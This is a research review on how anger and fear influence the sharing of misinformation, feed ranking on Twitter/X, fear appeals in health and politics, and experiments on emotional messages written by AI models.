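The formula follows from the average of exp(−2*vx*/*s*²), where *x* is the tally. The effects of drift and noise on this average cancel out, so it stays at its starting value of 1. When the person decides, the quantity equals exp(−2*va*/*s*²) with probability *p* and exp(2*va*/*s*²) with probability 1 − *p*. Setting its average to 1 and solving for *p* gives the formula.

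As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from the experiment, if *v*, *s* and the threshold are all 1, the person chooses correctly 88% of the time. Halving the threshold to 0.5 cuts this to 73%, and the average decision takes less than a third as long. The drift hasn't changed, so the person picks up evidence as well as before but stops collecting it too soon.

Suppose the correct choice is to share true headlines and not false ones. Halving the threshold then raises the sharing of false headlines from 12% to 27% and lowers the sharing of true ones from 88% to 73%. Haste alone therefore makes people less selective without making them share more overall. They share more overall only if they also start out leaning towards sharing. If the tally starts at 0.25 instead of zero, halving the threshold raises the sharing of false headlines from 21% to 54%, while the sharing of true ones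 drops only from 94% to 90%.

Alvarez-Zuzek, Grujic and Gallotti (2024), in *Drift Diffusion Model to understand (mis)information sharing dynamic in complex networks*, reanalysed data on online sharing and found some evidence of an instinctive inclination to share misleading news, which more deliberate thinking held back. An angry person who deliberates less would therefore be more inclined to share it.

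The experiment on thresholds was small, though, and it measured what students said they would share. Real decisions about sharing also have no correct answer of the kind the model uses, because whether something is true may be only a minor consideration for the people sharing it.

### Anxious people say they would share more

The evidence on fear mostly concerns anxiety, which is vaguer and longer-lasting than fear of a particular threat. Sun and Xie (2026), in *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?*, combined 31 studies of what leads people to share misinformation. Of the five factors they examined, anxiety had the strongest correlation with sharing (0.34), followed by agreement with what a person already believed (0.25) and other people's endorsement of the post (0.13).

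A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in anxiety statistically account for about 12% of the variation in sharing. It doesn't show which causes which, since reading and sharing a lot of alarming stories may make people anxious.

Two experiments suggest that anxiety can make people share more. Freiling, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media*, randomly assigned 719 Americans to feel anxious or relaxed, then showed them claims about COVID-19. Anxious people were more willing to believe and share every type of claim, including accurate ones and corrections, especially if they were Republicans. Anxiety therefore made people more likely to believe claims in general, but not necessarily worse at telling true claims from false ones.

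In the other experiment, 523 Americans spent two minutes writing about a personal experience that made them anxious or relaxed, then read about either the benefits or the risks of posting about gun laws. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Anxious but Posting?*, anxious participants were more likely to say they would post or join a discussion. Reading about benefits such as support from others also raised these intentions, while reading about the risk of hostile comments had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that people post to cope with anxiety, by looking for reassurance or for others who feel the same.

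Saying you would share a post is easy, however, and one pair of studies found that fearful people did less when the task required effort. In *When Fear Backfires*, Cheung-Blunden and Zhou (2025) showed Canadians ten short tweets, asked how many they would share, and then had them summarise the tweets in their own words. In the first study, 593 people read either neutral tweets or tweets about terrorism and illegal border crossings. In the second, 577 people read tweets about either COVID-19 or possible side effects of its vaccines.

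In both studies, more fearful people wanted to share more of the tweets, but they also wrote shorter summaries of the threatening ones and finished them sooner. Cheung-Blunden and Zhou conclude that fear attracts people to a message and then makes them want to get away from it. They claim in their subtitle that emotionality "reduces the online sharing of threatening messages", but they measured effort on a writing task, not actual sharing, and the effects on effort were small.

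In the first study, people who read about gunmen reported no more fear than people who read about the seasons, so the fear they reported probably predated the study. Anxious people might write shorter summaries for other reasons, such as being tired or distracted, but that wouldn't explain why the summaries in that study were shorter only for threatening tweets.

The findings are compatible if fear affects different kinds of sharing differently. Reposting takes no more effort than stating an intention to share, so fear may well increase it. Retelling a frightening story to a neighbour or writing a comment about it takes longer, and fear may hinder it. The summaries in the second study were also calmer than the originals, which suggests that a story becomes somewhat less frightening when people put it in their own words, whereas a repost keeps the original wording. But the results conflict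 even for simple sharing, since Chen's dissertation found that fear made people less willing to share political information they had judged true.

### The dispute over moral-emotional words

Much of the interest in online outrage goes back to a 2017 paper by Brady and colleagues, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. It linked the spread of tweets to moral-emotional words, such as "shameful", which express both a feeling and a moral judgement. In 2021, Burton, Cruz and Hahn questioned the finding in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, and Brady and Van Bavel carried out their own replication and meta-analysis. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of attempts to replicate the finding as mixed.

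They also point out that the original research compared tweets without accounting for who followed whom, a problem that more replications of the same kind wouldn't solve. If people who enjoy indignation choose to follow indignant accounts, those accounts' tweets will get more reposts, even if the words themselves have no effect and the algorithm treats every tweet alike.

Positive emotion seems to increase sharing too. The meta-analysis *Are Emotion-Expressing Messages More Shared on Social Media?* (Chen, Yan and Leach, 2022) found larger effects in studies of positive messages than in studies of negative messages or of both together. The claim that moral-emotional words make tweets spread is plausible, and the experiment on headlines with 730 Americans gives it some indirect support, but the size of any effect is uncertain. The earlier findings on emotional wording and belief also showed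 that a word that helps a post spread can make readers doubt it.

### How ranking turns reactions into reach

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including whether the user would repost a tweet, reply to it, or linger on it for at least two minutes. It placed tweets with higher predicted engagement nearer the top of the feed. If angry tweets get more replies, a system trained to predict replies will place them higher, even if it doesn't detect anger.

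Small differences in sharing can become large differences in reach. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of the people who see a post share it, and each share shows the post to 40 new people. Every 100 viewers then lead to 80 more, who lead to 64 more, and so on, for a total of 500. If the post is a little more infuriating and 2.2% of viewers share it, every 100 viewers lead to 88 more, and the total rises to about 830. If the extra engagement also causes the algorithm to show each share to 44 people instead of 40, every 100 viewers lead to about 97 more, and the total is over 3,000.

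In this example, two increases of 10% multiply the audience by six. Real posts run out of new readers, so their growth would stop sooner, and most spread far less to begin with. But the example shows why a modest effect of anger in an experiment could be larger in a feed, and why its size there is hard to predict.

### What Twitter's algorithm selected

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed users more angry tweets than they would see just from the accounts they chose to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel,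 and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They also expressed more anxiety, by 0.23, and more sadness, by 0.22. Among political tweets, the increase in anger was 0.75. GPT-4, a large language model, also rated the tweets, and its ratings led to similar conclusions.

Readers felt angrier too, by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets, though this increase was smaller than the increase in anger expressed in the tweets. They also felt slightly more anxious, sad and happy. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, since a platform presumably wants its users to come back.

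The algorithm also chose more tweets that expressed hostility to the other political side, and after reading its selection, people felt worse about that side by 0.17 standard deviations. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological one overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less (−0.18). This is evidence against the simplest defence of engagement ranking, that it gives people what they want.

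Milli and colleagues worked out what each person would have seen if the ten tweets they most wanted had come first. This selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so it would be too simple to conclude that users want a kinder feed.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than the average Twitter user, and the audit covered only one month. The audit may also underestimate the algorithm's influence. If people have learned that angry tweets do well and now write more of them, the chronological feed is angrier too, and comparing the feeds misses that part of the effect.

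### Newer experiments on X

Elon Musk had bought the company the previous autumn and was changing it during the audit, so later data are useful. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the American election of November 2024. A language model operated each account, playing one of 14 characters with a given age, background and political outlook. It decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

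Across more than 200,000 post views, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than the chronological feed. It did not contain significantly more left-leaning material, and for right-leaning characters it contained less. Toxicity isn't the same as anger, and a language model playing a conservative pensioner may not click on the same posts as a real one. But the result is in the same direction as the earlier audit's, even after almost two years of changes to the platform. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites further audits in which X's algorithm amplified low-credibility sources.

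An audit can show what a feed contains, but not how using it affects people. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

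Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes and 722 comments, compared with 2,781 likes and 145 comments in the chronological feed. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by political activists were 27% more common. The share of conservative posts was about 20% higher, and the share of liberal posts was 3% higher.

People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more than those who stayed. Their opinions on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on opinion. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose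 posts kept appearing after they switched it off. People who choose the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties, even though Milli and colleagues had found that people felt worse about the other side straight after reading tweets the algorithm had chosen. The immediate feeling may fade, or seven weeks may be too short to change an attitude people have held for years. A separate experiment did change these feelings by moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed.

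Gauthier and colleagues' experiment shows that a ranking algorithm can shift political opinion. But they didn't measure how angry the posts were, so the shift could have come from the activists' arguments, repetition or the missing news reports as easily as from outrage.

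## When do angry or frightening appeals change opinions and behaviour?

Frightening messages have a modest average effect on what people think and intend to do, at least about their health, and they work better when they also explain how to avoid the danger. Anger may change political opinions more than fear does. There is much less evidence that either emotion changes behaviour. People who show their own feelings can also lose some of their audience's trust.

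### How fear appeals work in theory

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against frightening messages. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, some stop paying attention, some become hostile toward the person delivering the message, and others forget it or play down the threat. One early theory held that persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls.

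The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, gives a different account. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls it one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. In this model, a reader first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. Otherwise, she becomes afraid and judges whether the remedy works and whether she could carry it out.

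People frightened by a message try to control the danger, usually by taking the message's advice, if they are confident about the remedy it recommends. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the message as manipulative.

Suppose a letter describes how bowel cancer kills and encloses a free home test. Many readers will do the test. If the letter instead recommends a scan that costs two months' wages, a frightened reader who can't afford it may decide that doctors exaggerate. Making the letter more frightening should then help when it offers the free test and backfire when it recommends a scan the reader can't afford. On this view, the right amount of fear depends on the remedy.

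### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of these ideas, is a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 participants. People who received the more frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A random person from this group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

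For comparison with experiments on political opinion, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations is about 7 points on a 0 to 100 scale if people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. But most of this research is about health. Everyone wants to avoid tetanus, whereas many people who see a frightening message about immigration will already disagree with it.

Frightening messages had a larger effect when they said that a remedy was available, and when they presented the threat as severe and likely to affect the audience. The effect was also larger for one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits, such as exercising, and in audiences with more women.

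These results support only part of Witte's model. Offering a remedy helped, as the model predicts, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired on average. Some people in each group may still have responded with denial, which a group average would not show.

Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, cautioned in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that the studies compared more frightening content with less frightening content, and not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. A more alarming leaflet usually also contains more information about the threat, so some of the effect may have come from that information. Albarracín also advised against relying on fear alone, because teaching people the skills they need to change will usually work better.

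The argument over fear appeals continued after the meta-analysis. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which some researchers, including Kok and colleagues, say that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Much of the uncertainty is about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the 54, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated. They showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in vaccine uptake. This is a reason not to assume that fear appeals that change attitudes also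 change behaviour, though a single null result doesn't prove that they can't.

### Anger, fear and political opinion

In the working paper *Emotions and Policy Views*, Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of anger and fear on opinions about climate policy. They showed participants either frightening or infuriating videos about wildfires in California, and showed a control group no video. The frightening videos showed a woman trapped in her car by a fire and another talking to firefighters from inside her burning home. The infuriating ones explained that the power company PG&E had started a deadly fire by failing to replace worn-out equipment, and had then received only a small fine.

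The anger videos changed all four outcomes that the researchers measured. Compared with the gap between Kamala Harris voters and Donald Trump voters, the shift was 22% for general attitudes to climate change, 12% for support for climate policies, 16% for support for policies that help poorer or more polluted communities, and 24% for willingness to do things like eat less meat or fly less. The fear videos had no significant effect on any of the four. *The Rise of Anger* (2026), a later version of the research, also reports that anger changed views on climate policy and that fear had no detectable effect.

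Witte's model offers one explanation. The fear videos showed people in terrible danger but gave viewers nothing to do about it, and the model predicts that fear appeals fail under those conditions. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows only that fear appeals are weak when they offer no remedy.

The comparison has two other problems. Viewers of the anger videos also learned that a company was to blame and that the government had let it off lightly, and they could calmly conclude from this that the government should be tougher on polluters. Each set of videos also raised both anger and fear to some extent.

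Algan and colleagues also excluded participants who skipped part of a video or couldn't say what it was about. The control group watched no video, so these exclusions may have left more patient people in the video groups. The researchers report that the groups had similar demographics and politics, but patience could still differ. This is less of a problem when comparing anger with fear, because both of those groups watched videos.

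An earlier experiment by the same team, just before the 2024 election, suggests that anger can push people in more than one political direction. Its main analyses compared about 2,160 Americans who watched the PG&E videos, relaxing scenery or no video. The PG&E group became more supportive of restrictions on trade and immigration, which are mostly Republican positions, and of redistribution, a mostly Democratic one. The effects on policy views were between 11% and 15% of the gap between the two candidates' voters, and the effect on trade policy was only marginally significant.

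The researchers argue that the experiment isolates the effect of emotion because the videos had nothing to do with trade or immigration. But the PG&E group also answered prompts about trade and immigration policies. The trade prompt mentioned China and asked what made them "really angry and revolted". Some of them may have become more protectionist because they had just written down their grievances against China.

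The PG&E group did not become more hostile to democracy or more populist, which fits evidence from elections. *Does Anger Drive Populism?* (Ali, Desmet and Wacziarg) found that angrier American counties voted more for populist candidates in 2016, but the link disappeared when the analysis accounted for other negative emotions and life satisfaction. General unhappiness therefore seems to explain the pattern better than anger does.

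Fear plays a larger role in surveys than in the climate experiment. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026) describes a British study of 418 people in which those who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. Fear may turn into dread when people see no way out, but a survey of current feelings can't establish that.

### Hearts on a calendar

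Experiments that measure opinion a few minutes after a video can't show whether the effect lasts until people vote. Cruz, Labonne and Trebbi (2026) followed voters for longer in *Campaigning to a Polarised Electorate*. During the 2019 Philippine Senate election, when Rodrigo Duterte was president, they worked with the opposition Liberal Party and randomly divided 195 villages into three equal groups.

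In one group, volunteers went door to door explaining the policies of the party's slate of eight candidates, and left a calendar with the same information. In another, they did the same but began with an emotional exercise in which voters put heart-shaped stickers on happy dates, such as birthdays, and then one on election day. The third group received no visits.

The visits increased reported voting for the eight candidates. After the election, 72% of people in the visited villages said they had voted for at least one of them, compared with 65% elsewhere. The sticker exercise increased support at first but later seemed to reduce it. Straight after the visit, people who had done the exercise planned to vote for an average of 0.12 more of the candidates than people who had only heard about policy, whose average was 2.59. After the election, they reported voting for 0.22 fewer than the policy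 group, whose average was 1.68.

The reversal may be due to politeness. The party's own volunteers recorded the voting plans, and people may not have wanted to disappoint a volunteer they had just spent a pleasant few minutes with. The later survey used sealed ballots that the interviewers couldn't see. If so, the stickers never won any votes, although politeness wouldn't explain why they lost some.

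Most of the loss came from voters who already disliked an ally of Duterte. The plain visit led them to vote for 0.69 more of the party's candidates, while the visit with stickers had no effect. Voters who knew little about that ally responded equally well to both kinds of visit, and the ally's supporters didn't change their votes after either. Perhaps Duterte's opponents were worried about the country and found the hearts frivolous, but Cruz and colleagues didn't test this.

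The exercise made people more likely to give the volunteers their phone number and, weeks later, to remember the visit. A campaign that judged its messages by these signs of engagement would have chosen the version that won fewer votes.

For ethical reasons, the researchers used only positive emotions, so the experiment can't show what anger or fear would have done. The party's staff expected negative emotions to be more powerful.

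### Showing a feeling and causing one

Campaigners can try to frighten an audience by describing a danger or by expressing their own fear. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) studied the second approach in six experiments with nearly 6,400 Americans. Participants read or saw a stranger's reaction to climate change, and the stranger was usually the same woman.

In one experiment, participants read an argument by Merrill for or against teaching climate change in schools, and some also read that thinking about the issue made her cry. Those participants rated her response as less appropriate, by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1 if they agreed with her and by 0.06 if they didn't.

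When Merrill's post about a climate report appeared as a TikTok screenshot, participants found her less sincere and less trustworthy if she looked sad than if she looked neutral, whether her words were sad or matter-of-fact. Among people who commented on the matter-of-fact version, 19% of those who saw no face asked for more information about the report, compared with 8% of those who saw the sad face. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but it suggests that the face drew attention away from the report.

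Other results were weaker. Sad messages seemed about as authentic in a private text as in a public post or a news article, and readers didn't think less of a journalist who quoted an emotional person.

The experiments described in Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* mainly measured how people judged Merrill, not whether she changed their minds, so the headline overstates the results. When Andrews and colleagues measured willingness to act on climate change, her tears did not change it. They tested only sadness and fear. An angry speaker might come across differently, since anger suggests that she intends to act.

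These results don't contradict the research on fear appeals. Andrews told the Cornell Chronicle that making people emotional is a good way to get them to care about an issue, but that expressing your own emotions won't necessarily change their minds. Similarly, emotional wording made readers more suspicious in the earlier experiments on false claims.

*Persuasion, Emotion, and Language* reports that the intention to persuade makes people use more emotional words without being asked to, even when an emotional appeal might backfire. People seem to have learned to associate persuasion with emotion, so the popularity of emotional appeals is poor evidence that these appeals work.

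### Which of these conditions AI could change

AI could make remedies easier to reach. A leaflet recommends the same remedy to everyone, but a chatbot can ask why someone hasn't booked a test, then find a clinic and fill in the form. If Witte's model is right, this help should make the same frightening facts more effective. Scammers can use the same method by inventing a threat to someone's savings and offering to fix it with one payment, which combines a severe threat with an easy, one-off remedy.

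AI also makes it easy to write a different message for each audience. In the Philippines, the party could have left the stickers out for Duterte's opponents if it had known who they were. Anger may be especially easy to adapt to different causes, since the PG&E videos and prompts increased both opposition to freer trade and support for redistribution. A system could direct one reader's anger at a foreign culprit and another's at a corporation. Experiments with chatbots have tested whether such tailoring persuades people any better than a good general message.

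Credibility is harder to fake. The Merrill experiments suggest that people would be very suspicious of a flood of AI-generated videos of strangers weeping. They would probably be less suspicious of a calm account of something frightening. A campaign can instruct a model to write one, although a model trained on human persuasion may have learned to overdo the emotion, as people often do. AI could also imitate someone the reader already trusts, but the experiments only covered strangers.

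Repetition is the condition that AI could change most easily, but the evidence on its effects is poor. Algan and colleagues showed people the videos and measured their opinions in the same survey, so their results can't show whether a month of infuriating videos would have a larger effect or just wear people out. The Philippine researchers meant their calendar to remind voters daily of happy occasions and of the party. Weeks later, interviewers saw it in about 12% of the homes that had received the emotional visit, twice the share for the plain visit, but voters who received the emotional visit had still chosen fewer of the party's candidates.

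## Can AI write messages that provoke anger and fear, and what do readers make of them?

AI models can write emotional messages on request, but many readers feel a different emotion from the intended one, or none at all. In the most detailed study of this question, emotional content that AI added to bad arguments made people worse at identifying the flaws, but hardly made the arguments more convincing. Frightening messages written by ChatGPT raised smokers' fear and sense of risk, but not their intention to quit. Few experiments have tested AI images or videos meant to anger or frighten people.

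### What models write by default and on request

*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) counted the emotional words in messages that 12 models, all now old, wrote on issues such as abortion and climate change. The researchers asked the models for emotional arguments, rational arguments, or simply arguments that would change someone's mind.

All the models used anxiety-related words most often when asked for emotional arguments, but even then such words were rare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 0.46% of its text, or about one word in 220.

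Anger followed a different pattern. Most models used more anger-related words by default than when asked for a specific style, and more in rational arguments than in emotional ones. The researchers see this as a default tendency towards angry argument. But counting words can't distinguish an angry argument from a calm one about something that makes people angry. A sober case against the death penalty, for example, may well mention hatred. The requests for emotional and rational arguments also described the reader's gender and personality, while the default request did not, so they differed in more than style.

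The emotional messages also contained more words linked to reasoning, such as words expressing insight or certainty, than the rational messages did.

Models have tended to sound more moral than people, but not angrier. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) found that arguments by Claude 3 Opus used more moral language than human arguments but were no more emotional. However, the study measured emotion by subtracting negative words from positive ones, so a text full of both would have looked neutral.

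Models can also add emotion without being asked. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays increased the density of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%. Human revisers typically changed either density by less than 5%. A resident who asks a model to tidy up a complaint to the council may therefore send a more emotional one than she meant to.

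### Adding emotion to bad arguments

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had eight models add emotion to fallacious arguments, whose reasons don't support their conclusions. The models had to keep the faulty logic while aiming to evoke anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise. They did this by adding a personal story or a mental picture, or by choosing more vivid or loaded words.

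One of the original arguments is that more and more people are keeping ferrets, so ferrets must make wonderful pets. This appeal to popularity fails because people also buy unsuitable pets when they are in fashion. The emotional version keeps the argument and adds a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. The argument is no stronger, but a reader who is picturing ferrets may not stop to ask whether their popularity shows that they make good pets.

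The new sentence also gives the reader a reason to want a ferret, since playfulness is a good quality in a pet. Some of the effect of "emotional" additions like this one could therefore come from their content.

In a check of 200 outputs, the models had made the argument more emotional in 94% of cases and preserved the fallacy in 89%. They were much worse at producing the particular emotion the researchers had requested. People saw a different emotion in the text in 74% of cases, only a little better than the 83% expected from picking one of the six emotions at random.

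The people judging the texts often disagreed about the emotion, so whether a model succeeded depended partly on who was reading. Newer models may well write fear more convincingly, but they can't remove that disagreement.

For the main experiment, the researchers chose four of the models and dropped vivid language because it had often changed the logic of the arguments. They used 200 original arguments and 800 emotional versions. Three people judged each one. The judges were native English speakers in the US or UK who had completed higher education. They said which emotion they felt most strongly, picked one of five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was.

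The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how often people were right when they named a given fallacy with how often they caught it when it was present. The score was 0.563 for the original arguments and averaged about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a fall of about 0.08. The paper reports this as a 14.5% fall, relative to the original score.

People still called 86% of the emotional arguments fallacious, compared with 91% of the originals, so the emotional versions mainly made it harder to say what the flaw was. Someone who can't name a flaw will struggle to explain it to others in a debate, but she may still reject the argument.

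The convincingness ratings support this reading. Emotional versions scored only 0.04 standard deviations higher than the originals, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible, "not convincing at all". The arguments were textbook examples of bad reasoning, so emotion might have a larger effect on plausible arguments.

Added length doesn't explain the fall in F1, because versions with more added words were, if anything, easier to judge. For three of the four models, the most harmful method was loaded wording, which added only four or five words on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that a story or mental picture leaves the original argument separate, so readers can still inspect it, while loaded words blend into the argument and make the flaw harder to see.

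The experiment's main weakness is that it compared human originals only with emotional AI rewrites, not neutral ones, so some of the fall could come from AI rewriting in general. The earlier experiments did include plain versions, and they found that emotional wording usually lowered belief. The two results are compatible, because a reader can distrust an argument's tone without working out what is wrong with its logic.

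### Fear, sadness and enjoyment

Readers reported no emotion in almost half of their judgements. When they did report one, it was most often sadness and least often fear. How well they identified fallacies varied with what they felt:

| Strongest emotion felt | F1 |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 |
| Anger | 0.501 |
| Surprise | 0.464 |
| Disgust | 0.461 |
| None | 0.437 |
| Sadness | 0.337 |
| Fear | 0.283 |

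Frightened readers did significantly worse than readers who felt nothing (p = 0.023). Sad readers also did worse, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Both groups did significantly worse than readers who felt enjoyment. The result for fear is fragile because fear was the rarest emotion and one of six that the researchers compared with feeling nothing.

Readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment found the arguments more convincing than readers who felt nothing did. Chen and colleagues suggest that fear and sadness interfere with reasoning, while enjoyment makes people more open to an argument without stopping them from examining it.

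The comparison can't establish that fear caused belief, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to feel afraid. As in the Austrian survey, belief may have caused the fear. That would explain the results for fear and sadness fairly well, but not why enjoyment was associated with both better detection and higher convincingness.

The results for anger also fit the Austrian pattern. Angry readers identified fallacies at least as well as readers who felt no emotion, and found the arguments less convincing. Some may have been angry at the bad reasoning.

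### Frightening smokers

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) gives better evidence about fear because it randomly assigned 480 American smokers to read different messages. The researchers gave ChatGPT facts about lesser-known effects of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures, and asked it to write either a sombre message or a humorous one. A control group read about how tobacco plants grow.

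Smokers who read the sombre messages reported more fear than those who read the humorous ones (2.45 versus 2.05 on a five-point scale). They also rated themselves more likely to suffer the health effects (1.85 versus 1.26 on a scale from −5 to 5). Both types of message covered the same effects, so the difference probably comes from the tone rather than the facts. The sombre messages also prompted less counterarguing, perhaps because some smokers found the jokes inappropriate.

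Neither type of message made smokers significantly more likely than the control message did to say they would quit. Seeing one message once may not be enough to change an addiction. The result also fits Witte's model of fear appeals, since smokers who have tried to quit and failed may doubt that they can. Chang and colleagues raise a similar possibility.

A label attributed each message to either AI or human experts. Smokers rated the experts as more credible than the AI (5.85 against 5.49 out of 7), but the label made no difference to their fear, perceived risk or intentions. The experiment didn't include messages by human writers, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's messages are more or less frightening than a health campaigner's.

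### Are calm AI messages more persuasive?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers for its claim that emotional AI messages "appear to be less persuasive" than logical, unemotional ones, but they don't show this.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had AI models rewrite political adverts to suit people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a liking for novelty. People rated ChatGPT's adverts as slightly more persuasive when the adverts matched their own level of openness. The researchers did not compare emotional adverts with rational ones, and an advert that promises adventure may be just as emotional as one that promises tradition.

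*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. AI messages raised support for policies such as an assault weapons ban by about 2 to 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale. In the two experiments that also used messages by ordinary people, the AI messages worked about as well as the human ones.

Readers thought whoever wrote the AI messages was more logical and less angry than the human writers, although about 94% of readers assumed that a human had written what they read. In a statistical analysis of what might explain the persuasion, the AI messages gained about 0.3 points of policy support from seeming less angry, and the human messages gained a roughly equal amount from seeming more original.

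This is weak evidence that an angry tone puts a writer at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues gave the model no instructions about style, so they did not compare emotional AI messages with rational ones. Calm authors may also have written better arguments, and the researchers warn that this type of analysis is poor at identifying causes. When software scored the texts, it showed no significant difference in overall emotional tone between AI and human messages.

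A fairer test would change only how emotional an argument is. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research in which Chen and Eger used GPT-4o to add emotion to arguments or remove it. In more than half of cases, this did not change how convincing people found the arguments. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt. Chen and Eger treated all emotions as one category, so we can learn little from the result about anger or fear in particular.

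*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which people rated AI-written corrections of health misinformation as more emotionally appealing and more logical than human-written ones, but rated their source as less credible.

### Appeals for money

Donation appeals are useful to study because researchers can measure what people do as well as what they say. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short posts from cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by people, and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. The instructions encouraged both the model and the human writers to use emotionally engaging language.

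In the first experiment, where the human writers had academic training in behavioural science, participants gave an average of 14.2% of the bonus to each AI post and 12.7% to each human one. In the second, where the human writers were members of the public competing for a $10 prize, participants gave 13.3% to each AI post and 10.5% to each human one. Participants also rated the AI posts as more persuasive.

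The differences amount to less than a third of a cent per post, and participants were giving away money they had just received. They also saw all six posts on one page, which encourages comparisons that people rarely make in a feed. Caffier and colleagues didn't test professional fundraisers, who might have beaten the model.

The AI posts used more positive and more moral language than the human ones, but not significantly more negative language. The model therefore matched or beat amateurs at emotional writing without relying on alarm, even though the subject was cancer. The experiments can't show that the emotional language caused the donations, because the AI posts also used longer words and a more varied vocabulary.

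The researchers also tailored some posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. Accurately tailored posts raised more donations than a general post in the second experiment but not in the first. Posts tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than accurately tailored ones, a risk for anyone who uses poor data to target emotional messages.

### Images and video

Images can frighten people without conveying any information, and AI images sometimes do so by accident. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people who checked AI images for safety mentioned fear more than any other emotion. Nearly half of the 233 mentions of fear concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that the same people considered harmless. Some found distorted or ambiguous pictures disturbing. Anger was also common, often because an image seemed stereotyped, offensive or misleading.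 Viewers may therefore get angry at a fake picture that was meant to make them angry about an event.

Psychologists have begun to use AI-generated images to provoke negative emotions in the laboratory. *Beyond traditional stimuli* recommends them as an alternative to standard photo sets, which participants may have seen too often. But the researchers didn't systematically check whether participants knew that AI had made the images, and this knowledge can matter a great deal outside the laboratory.

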